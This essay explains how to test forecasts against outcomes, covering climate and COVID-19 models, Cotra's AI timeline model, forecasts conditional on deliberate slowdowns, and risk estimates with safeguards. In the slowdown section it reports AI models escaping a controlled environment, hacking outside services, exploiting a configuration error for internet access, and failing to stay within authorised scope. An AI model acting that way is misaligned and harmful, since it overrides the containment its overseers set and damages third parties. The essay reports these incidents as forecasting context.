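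Most of the excess forcing came from methane and from halocarbons, a family of gases once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The methane error was mostly an ordinary mistake about an input, but the halocarbon error was partly the effect of an intervention. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out many halocarbons because they destroy the ozone layer, and this is one reason halocarbon concentrations grew more slowly than Scenario B assumed.

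The study's correction doesn't separate the two. Hansen's model takes gas concentrations as inputs and doesn't represent treaties, so to fill in the third bracket someone would first have to estimate how much halocarbon the world would have released without the Protocol. Testing the model's physics doesn't require that estimate, because the test depends only on the gases actually in the air.

### COVID-19 scenarios

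Epidemiologists can run similar tests within months. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. In each round, four to nine modelling teams worked from the same four scenarios. These usually combined a high and a low value for each of two uncertain quantities, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads.

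Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, judged the scenarios and the projections separately. They first checked whether the true value of each uncertain quantity fell between the high and low assumptions. They found adequate data for 19 of the 28 quantities, and the true value was within the range for 14 of those 19. They could not check the assumptions about how far people followed restrictions such as distancing, because they had no good data on this.

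New variants were the biggest problem for the scenarios. Howerton and colleagues treated all the scenarios in a round as invalid once a variant that none of them had included made up more than half of US infections. This happened in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection, and ruled out 79 of 400 projected weeks. For the rest, they chose the scenario closest to what happened, or two scenarios if the data did not show which was closer. They judged the models on 292 weeks.

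In those weeks, the 95% intervals of the teams' combined projection contained the actual number of cases only 79% of the time, and those of a typical single model only 40%. The scenarios were close to reality, so most of the shortfall is probably model error, and the models' intervals were much too narrow. The combined projection was still useful, since its error for cases was 46% lower than that of a forecast that cases would stay at their current level.

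Good assumptions did not guarantee good projections:

| Rounds | Assumptions compared with reality | Projections |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 (Delta variant) | Spread of the variant inside the range; vaccine uptake inside it in round 6 only | Missed the timing and size of the wave; worst of any period |
| 11–12 (Omicron variant) | Everything inside the range | Followed the wave closely |
| 13 | Loss of immunity over time inside the range | Poor, and quickly got worse |
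| 16 | Vaccine uptake too high in every scenario | Good |

Several things probably caused the Delta projections to fail, including unexpectedly fast fading of vaccine protection and changes in people's behaviour when cases were low in early summer. The good results in round 16 are harder to interpret. Vaccine uptake may have made little difference by then, or another mistake may have offset the wrong assumption. Across all rounds, the scenarios closest to reality gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues concluded that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

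Even the closest scenario could differ from what happened, and this method can't measure how much that difference contributed to the error. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with the true input values might be a better test, but they did not do so. Thirteen teams had built separate models and changed them from round to round, so a rerun would have required every team to keep its old versions.

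### Biological anchors

Some AI forecasting models are easier to rerun because they are small and their inputs are public. The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), with a median of about 2050. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined TAI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

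Cotra's model has four main inputs. Three determine how much computation developers can use: its price, how much they will spend on it, and algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. The fourth is how much computation it takes to train transformative AI. Nobody knew this, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology (the "anchors" of the title), such as the amount of computation a human brain performs.

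Later work helps to check Cotra's numbers. In 2023 Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, reran Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's date now looked too late. The table gives computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

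| Input | Cotra in 2020 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Steady fall | FLOP per dollar up about 35% a year; Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra's figure close |
| Spending | Steady rise | Up about 2.5 times a year; Astral Codex Ten again considers her close |
| Algorithmic progress | Efficiency up about 1.3 times a year | Up about 3 times a year |
| Computation required | About 10³⁵ FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Still unknown; Crox infers 2 × 10³² for a similar milestone |

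Cotra also left out the length of training runs. Runs have grown longer, so developers have increased their use of computation faster than spending and prices alone would suggest. Physical computation grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year in Davidson's original settings, compared with 3.6 or more in Epoch's data.

A stripped-down version of the model shows how much these differences matter. If effective computation (physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows at a constant rate, then

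years until TAI = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ log₁₀ (growth per year)

With the 12 orders of magnitude that separated GPT-3 from Cotra's requirement and Davidson's growth rates, the model gives a date close to Cotra's own:

| Growth in physical computation | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (original) | 1.3 (original) | 30.6 | 2051 |
| 1.9 (original) | 3.0 (corrected) | 15.9 | 2036 |
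| 3.6 (corrected) | 1.3 (original) | 17.9 | 2038 |
| 3.6 (corrected) | 3.0 (corrected) | 11.6 | 2032 |

Correcting both growth rates brings the date forward by 19 years. Averaged over the two orders in which the corrections can be applied, algorithmic progress accounts for about 10.5 of those years and physical computation for 8.5. This version ignores limits on spending, which would slow growth in the later years, so it probably exaggerates the shift.

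Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecast, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, meaning efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't improve their methods by testing them on a system that nobody has built.

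In the simplified model, the unadjusted rate of 1.7 would have given a date of about 2044, so her adjustment added roughly seven years. The rest of the gap down to 2036 is because progress on AlexNet was a poor guide to progress at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten says later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

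### What the rerun can and can't test

Crox's rerun of Davidson's full model produced four dates for the automation of the whole economy:

| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower computation requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates, which roughly matches the table if the growth rates are updated first. Averaged over both orders, the growth rates account for about 4 of the 11 years and the lower requirement for about 7. Epoch's numbers alone move Davidson's model only to late 2034, not to 2030 as Astral Codex Ten says. Crox's headline date of around 2030 also depends on the lower requirement, and it averages optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

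Of these inputs, only the growth rates have been observed. Crox got the lower requirement by assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then using Davidson's estimate of how much more computation it takes to get from there to 100%. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Replacing the requirement therefore changes an uncertain part of the model on the basis of judgement. The rerun with observed inputs supports a shift of about five years, and the evidence for the rest of the shift is weaker.

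The same distinction matters in the argument about who was right in 2020. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with a sound framework and blames one badly estimated parameter. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the computation requirement was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It also points out that Kokotajlo, who praised her model, replaced the anchors with his own estimate. Crox's figures partly support this reply, since changing the requirement moved the date more than changing the growth rates did, but they don't settle the matter because his new requirement is also a guess.

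Nobody can calculate the model error in Cotra's forecast yet, because the outcome, Y, is not yet known. The climate and COVID-19 studies compared models with what happened, but the retrospectives on Cotra compare a corrected forecast with what forecasters believed at the time. Astral Codex Ten counts it in the model's favour that 2030 "matches the current vibes". Those beliefs have since changed. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, although that is a different milestone. The retrospectives have measured some of Cotra's input errors, but her model's predictions could still prove too early or too late.

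The third bracket is missing too. According to a commenter who quotes it, Cotra's report did not model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". If a government capped computation, an analyst could enter the lower amount in the model, but the model would not show how much of the reduction the cap had caused.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

Cotra revised her forecast long before these retrospectives appeared. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported that her median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. The range between her 10% and 60% dates went from roughly 2032–2064 to 2026–2050.

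In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) listed her reasons for the update roughly in order of importance. The first was that she had lowered the bar for the abilities that transformative AI needs. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. She kept the same definition of transformative AI but changed the abilities she thought were needed to reach it, much as Kokotajlo did in 2026 when he cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder.

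Her second reason followed from the first. She had expected transformative AI to need the ability to learn new skills quickly, which would be expensive to train. A system that only had to speed up AI research would probably not need that ability. Neither reason corrects a measured input, so rerunning her 2020 model with better data on prices, spending or algorithms could not have reproduced this revision.

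A commenter asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, having heard that recent data suggested one year. In the stripped-down model, doubling every year would have moved the date from 2051 to about 2041. Evidence of a large input error was therefore starting to appear in 2022, when she shortened her forecast by ten years mainly for other reasons. Her new median was close to what a corrected input would have given.

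One new finding moved her forecast the other way. Her model fixed the size of the AI system by comparison with the brain, then calculated how much data it would need. In 2022 the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should train a system of a given size on more data than earlier work had suggested, which raised the amount of computation needed for training in her model. One commenter thought this was backwards, because the study had shown developers how to get better results from the same computation. Both readings are consistent, but they start from different assumptions, and rerunning a model with new data can't show which is right. The finding means that transformative AI needs more computation if it must be as large as a brain, but less if it only has to reach a certain level of performance.

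### Forecasts that nobody can rerun

Davidson's model is still available online, but Crox found the interactive version too crude for fine adjustments, so he used spreadsheets for his detailed scenarios and lost the model's feedback loops. A model may therefore be only partly testable even if its code is still available.

Many older AI forecasts, including those of most expert panels and Kokotajlo's 2018 Metaculus entry, did not come from a model. Cotra gave reasons for her personal probabilities in 2022, but no formula for turning those reasons into dates. She wrote that her 2020 views had "bounced around quite a lot" depending on the day and how someone phrased the question. An analyst can compare such forecasts with the outcome but can't work out what the forecaster would have said with better information about spending or algorithms.

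Forecasters can still check the intermediate steps of a forecast if they wrote them down. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the same team as *AI 2027*, compares the scenario's predictions for that year with events and links to a spreadsheet of the results. Adjusting the scenario for the observed pace put its transition from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This kind of check shows whether events are ahead of the scenario or behind it, but not whether a delay came from slower spending, weaker algorithms or a mistake about how the two combine.

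The climate study suggests that forecasts can still be tested without working code. Hausfather and colleagues tested models from the 1970s using only the published papers. Where a paper gave formulas or tables, they recalculated the forcing from those, and otherwise they read the values off the graphs. If an AI forecaster published the growth in computation she assumed for each year alongside the capabilities she expected in that year, others could run the same rough test decades later.

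## AI timelines when developers slow down on purpose

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has based all its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had not clearly specified a pace for its earlier dates, though some of its forecasters already assumed full speed. Lifland and colleagues admitted they had not thought much about the question before. They considered assuming full speed more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

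The definition of Automated Coder (AC) stayed the same, but the forecast's target changed. Suppose the middle column below shows a forecaster's views about a milestone if nobody slows down, and she also thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays everything by three years.

| Arrival by the end of | If nobody slows down | Allowing for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 17.5% |
| 2028 | 50% | 35% |
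| 2029 | 65% | 45.5% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60% |

Her median is the end of 2028 in the middle column and about April 2030 in the right-hand column. If she published the later date in spring and the earlier one in summer, readers would see a 16-month revision, even though she hadn't learned anything new or changed her mind.

Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from mid-2028 in April to November 2027 in August, and Lifland's moved from mid-2030 to January 2030. Part of either shift may come from no longer allowing for slowdowns, but either man may have already assumed full speed in April. The group did not say which authors had allowed for slowdowns in April, so outsiders can't convert the April dates to the August assumption of full speed.

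The condition has also changed slightly since August. The August wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", rules out even a short pause if read literally. The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which would probably allow a short pause at one company.

### What the companies paused

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on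 hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer while smaller-scale training continued. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, and a forecaster who took this as the start of the pause would count 29 days. OpenAI's announcement came on 23 October, three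 weeks after training resumed, and until then outsiders could easily have believed that the pause was continuing.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November.

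Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It has since delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic's next model will not start this stage until at least January. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no safety incident had prompted it. He also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

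| Company and period | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on latest models for deployment | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, to 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the 2-week pause |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; later version released by late November |
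| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of next model | At least 6 weeks |

None of these measures stopped all of a company's research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale experiments, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Such transfers slow progress, but the slowdown has no obvious start or end date.

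Outsiders can't verify most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is some evidence against this, because the company had already told investors there about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches believes that the company did move something, though it is otherwise scornful of the announcement.

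### Why forecast a world without slowdowns

A forecaster who assumes that developers won't slow down on purpose can concentrate on technology. She doesn't need to predict the next election, how much the next incident will frighten executives, or how people will react to her forecast. Readers who disagree with her about politics can still use the date she forecasts.

A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown gives policymakers a baseline. A minister considering a law to slow AI down needs to know what will happen without it. If a forecast already includes a 30% chance of such a law, he will underestimate what the law would achieve. He may also decide that the problem is less urgent because forecasters expect him to act.

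The AI Futures Project has used its model in this way. The training-run simulation that it added in August lets it estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, then compared three measures. The figures are median delays to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
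|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts 6 weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Amodei proposed the last of these as a legal requirement for all frontier companies. In his estimate for it, Lifland generously assumes that companies apply the waiting period to every small improvement in a model. He stresses that the uncertainty is large, and thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even so, the comparison is more useful to policymakers than a single date. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a short waiting period for every model delays these milestones more than a longer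 postponement of one training run.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue for conditional questions on similar grounds in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND. They say decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a bare probability, such as a 20% chance of some event, doesn't show whether a given action would change it. They want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Lifland's table comes much closer to meeting this request than a single full-speed date, which covers only the fastest scenario.

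### Why forecast what will actually happen

Most people who plan around AI can't choose how fast it develops. A university designing a four-year degree, or an army ordering equipment for the 2030s, has to deal with the actual pace of development, including any slowdowns caused by laws or pauses. If a forecaster leaves those slowdowns out, every planner has to estimate them alone, usually knowing less about the AI industry than the forecaster does.

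Sarma and colleagues would partly disagree, because they think planners should prepare for a range of plausible futures, as defence planners prepare for contingencies without agreeing on their probabilities. But planners with limited budgets need at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on preparing for each future.

An unconditional forecast is also easier to score, because the milestone either arrives by the stated date or doesn't. If a forecast assumes that nobody slows down, its author and her critics may disagree about whether it still counts after an eleven-day pause. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and conditions that often fail would make that shortage worse.

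Forecasters also disagree about what counts as full speed. OpenAI halted training in September because its containment had failed. One could call this a deliberate slowdown, or argue that fixing the containment was part of going as fast as possible, because training a model that escapes onto the internet was never feasible. Forecasters can ignore this dispute if their forecasts aren't conditional on developers going at full speed.

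The prediction platform Metaculus takes the unconditional approach. Its long-running question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so forecasters should move their dates later when they expect more pauses. They also have to allow for secrecy, since a system that a company builds but doesn't announce won't resolve the question. A shelved release could therefore delay the Metaculus question's resolution without delaying AC, which depends only on what the leading company has internally.

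The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is conditional on AGI arriving this century, not on whether anyone slows it down. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

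The difference between two groups' dates doesn't show how much delay people expect from pauses. Mowshowitz wrote in November that, contrary to the AI Futures Project, he thought an SAR in 2027 had slightly less than a 50% chance. The group's forecast assumed no substantial slowdown. Mowshowitz stated no such condition for 2027, though he did for a later date in his next sentence. Some of the disagreement may be about politics, but readers can't tell how much from either side's numbers.

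### Voiding the forecast

When a condition fails, the simplest response is to void the forecast, as some prediction markets do when they refund conditional bets. Voiding keeps the forecaster from inventing a convenient correction afterwards, but it discards a lot of evidence if the condition is strict. For example, a condition that allowed no pauses would void a forecast over OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, even though 11 days is less than 1% of the time between August 2026 and Lifland's median of January 2030.

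Voiding forecasts when developers pause also biases the record, because companies are more likely to pause when AI is advancing quickly. OpenAI paused in both August and September after its models showed they could get out of the environments meant to hold them. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 at full speed, and that something alarming provokes a pause in 60% of the futures on course to meet that deadline but in 10% of the others. Out of 100 futures, 65 have no pause, and the milestone arrives by the deadline in 20 of those 65, or 31% rather than 50%.

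If scorers void forecasts whenever developers pause, a forecaster who correctly gave a 50% chance of arrival at full speed will look overconfident in the remaining cases, and one who gave 31% will get the best score. The 50% is the chance of arrival if someone could prevent every pause, whereas the 31% is the chance in futures where no pause happens to occur. Policymakers usually want the first number, but this scoring method rewards the second. The more strongly danger provokes pauses, the larger the gap between them.

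### Adjusting the clock

An analyst can instead keep the forecast and move its date back by the time lost:

adjusted date = forecast date + Σ (length of each pause × share of progress it stopped)

Forecasters know roughly how long the delays are, but not how much of each delay to add to their timelines. Kokotajlo's August median for AC was November 2027. Adding all six weeks of Anthropic's pretraining delay would move that date to around the turn of the year, while Lifland's model implies adding two or three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. The gap is probably so wide because researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run starts later but uses better methods.

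Using the second figure would mean judging the AI Futures Project's forecast partly with its own model. If the model underestimates how much pauses delay progress, the corrected deadline will also be too early. An independent estimate of the delay would be better, or at least a range that includes other people's estimates.

The correction also depends on how far behind the company's rivals are. If the leading company would have reached AC in month 20 and its closest rival in month 21, a three-month pause by the leader delays the first arrival by only one month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the lead between the top American companies at zero to two months. If that is still right, a pause of any length by one company can delay the first arrival by at most two months, unless its rivals depend on its work or slow down too. Adding up the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic would also overstate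 the time lost, because neither company's pause stopped the other.

Pauses also affect the data used to forecast later progress at full speed. Suppose a capability index doubles twice in a year during which all companies pause development for one month. The measured doubling time is six months, but at full speed it would have been five and a half. A forecaster who extrapolates ten more doublings from the measured rate will get a date five months too late for a world without pauses. Delayed releases cause a similar error. Tech Trenches reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Plotting capability against general release dates would place that model about four months too late.

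### Measuring the pace of a scenario

Analysts can also check whether earlier steps in a forecast happened on time, as the AI Futures Project does for *AI 2027*. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, later compares it with events, and adjusts the rest of the trajectory to match the observed speed. The comparison produces a pace, where 100% means events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast.

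At the end of 2025 the overall pace was about 65%, but the individual measures differed widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% by mid-2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
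| 80% time horizon | Central trajectory of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times as fast |

The aggregate depends on how the group combines the measures. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The group preferred the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it did not want these to dominate. By August 2026 it put the pace at roughly 70–90%, but it had also dropped some old predictions and changed how it graded uplift, so the rise from 65% is not a reliable measure of acceleration.

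Dividing the scenario's timetable by the pace gives a date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has coding fully automated by about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, full automation takes 28 months and arrives in August 2027. At 60%, it takes 35 months and arrives in March 2028. These results match the mid-2027 and early 2028 dates that Lifland and colleagues give for AC.

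The grading can show that a pause did not cause a delay. Events were already behind the scenario at the end of 2025, before any of the 2026 pauses, so the pauses can't explain that shortfall. The grading can also show how long a halt would have to be to explain a later shortfall. Suppose the pace had been 80% and fell to 60% over the next six months. A pause that caused the whole drop would have to be equivalent to stopping all progress everywhere for a quarter of that time, or six and a half weeks. If the companies' records show a two-week pause at one of them, most of the drop had another cause.

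The method can't detect a short pause. Between April 2025 and August 2026, a complete two-week stop at every company would have lowered a pace of 80% to about 78%. The August estimate ranged from 70% to 90%, and moving from the top of that range to the bottom would take a worldwide halt of about three and a half months. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 came close to that.

The measured pace of progress can also fall without development slowing. The estimate in *AI 2027* of how much AI was helping researchers at the start of the scenario was lowered after publication. The uplift measure then showed slow progress, largely because the starting point had changed. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings at Anthropic to put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. This estimate came after OpenAI's two training pauses, but it does not show that the pauses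 sped up progress, because the August figure combined many measures across the industry, while the November one tracked a single quantity at Anthropic.

Separate measures are more useful than the aggregate for identifying a pause. A halt in reinforcement learning should delay new models and better test scores, while revenue from existing products keeps growing for a while. If investors had lost interest, revenue growth and spending on computing power would probably have slowed too. This comparison works best if, before looking at the results, forecasters write down which measures a pause should affect.

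### Publishing both forecasts

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of forecast. She can publish one for a world without a slowdown and one for the world as it will unfold, together with the probability that no slowdown happens. Write C for "no slowdown" and Y for "the milestone arrives by the end of 2028". Then

P(Y) = P(C) × P(Y if C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(Y if not C)

Here is an invented forecast and three ways it might change:

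| | Original | Slowdown more likely | Faster technical progress | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no slowdown | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Arrival by end of 2028 without a slowdown | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Arrival by end of 2028 with a slowdown | 25% | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Overall chance of arrival by end of 2028 | 39% | 32% | 51% | 43% |

The overall forecast, in the last column, rises by only four points. A reader who saw only that column would miss that the forecaster had become much more optimistic about the technology and had halved her estimate of the chance that companies would go at full speed. Amodei's essay and OpenAI's statement of the same day, which Yicai reports in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), should mainly change the first row. OpenAI proposed a cap, adjustable over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said that its September pause had put it at a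 real competitive disadvantage. Both are evidence about how willing companies are to slow down, but only weak evidence about how fast they could go.

Publishing all the rows also solves much of the scoring problem. The original forecast gives 24% to arrival without a slowdown, 16% to no arrival without one, 15% to arrival despite a slowdown and 45% to no arrival with one. One of the four must happen, so nobody has to void the forecast. A logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, can also be split into two parts. If a slowdown happens and the milestone doesn't arrive, the score is log 0.45, which equals log 0.60 plus log 0.75. The first part scores her judgement about the slowdown, and the second scores her judgement about the technology given that slowdown.

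The second row has to describe futures in which no slowdown happens to occur. If she expects alarming progress to provoke pauses, the number in that row will be lower than her forecast for a world where someone prevents every pause, as with the 31% and 50% above. She should publish the higher number too, labelled as a forecast for comparing policies, and leave it out of the formula.

She also has to define a slowdown before one happens. Suppose she chose "a frontier company halts any stage of training its most capable models for more than 30 days in total". OpenAI's two-week and eleven-day pauses add up to 25 days and would not count, though its longer hold on one large run might. Anthropic's pretraining delay would count, even though in Lifland's model it sets progress back only two or three days. A threshold based on the share of planned training compute left unused would track lost progress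 better, but outsiders can't see the plans. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. They could record the plan in advance and confirm how far the company departed from it.

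## Risk forecasts when safeguards reduce the risk

A pause changes when a capability arrives. A safeguard, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, changes how much harm people can do with the capability once they have it. Forecasters can therefore estimate two different quantities, the risk before safeguards and the risk after them. In a simple model,

risk before safeguards = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

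risk after safeguards = risk before safeguards × (1 − share of it that safeguards remove)

The number of attempts is a measure of exposure. For harm that an AI system causes by itself, exposure would be the amount of work people let it do unsupervised. Here is an invented forecast and four changes, each of which doubles the risk after safeguards:

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Share removed | Risk before | Risk after |
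|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 10 | 0.1% | 80% | 1% | 0.2% |
| More capable AI | 10 | 0.2% | 80% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Greater exposure | 20 | 0.1% | 80% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Weaker safeguards | 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Corrected method | 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 1% | 0.4% |

In the bottom row, the forecaster discovers that her safeguard test had counted some successful attacks as blocked. The risk was 0.4% all along. Her new numbers are the same as if the safeguards had weakened, so readers need to know why she revised them. Someone should repair weakened safeguards, but if the old test was wrong, people may also have to reconsider decisions that relied on it.

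Publishing an estimate of the risk without safeguards helps distinguish the other rows. That estimate doubles if AI becomes more capable or more people try to misuse it, and stays the same if the safeguards weaken.

A forecast can also stay the same while the risks behind it change. If AI makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed and better safeguards remove 96% of the risk, the annual risk after safeguards is still 0.2%. But if the safeguards fail completely, the annual risk is now 5% instead of 1%.

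### The 2025 study of biological risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a panel estimated how large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They gave the probability that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any condition and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards. These are the experts' median answers:

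| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the bottom row would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They would also require the major economies to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material check their customers and orders. Together, these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the baseline, or about nine tenths. An AI company that only protects its own models can't claim the whole reduction.

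The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Most of the panel expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Individual virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities and o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

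The revision is easy to explain because the panel had said in advance how much this capability would matter. Anyone who accepts the experts' numbers should raise their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI passes the test, and attribute the change to capability. If the institute had asked only for the overall risk, then asked again a year later, a rise to 1.5% could have come from new AI systems, a news story about a laboratory leak or a different mix of experts.

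The design also separates mistakes about timing from mistakes about danger. Anyone can already check that the panel was wrong about when AI would pass the test, but the early result doesn't show whether it was also wrong about how dangerous such an AI would be.

The conditional forecast of 1.5% doesn't measure the effect of virology skill alone, because an AI system that passes the virology test is probably good at other things too. The institute asked about thirteen capabilities, several of which raised the forecast by similar amounts. Adding those increases together would count much of the same risk several times.

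The study also gives no headline figure for AI that passes the virology test with safeguards in place, because the 0.4% is for the influenza condition. A forecaster could estimate about 0.43% by assuming that the safeguards remove the same share of the added risk in both cases, but she should label that assumption as her own.

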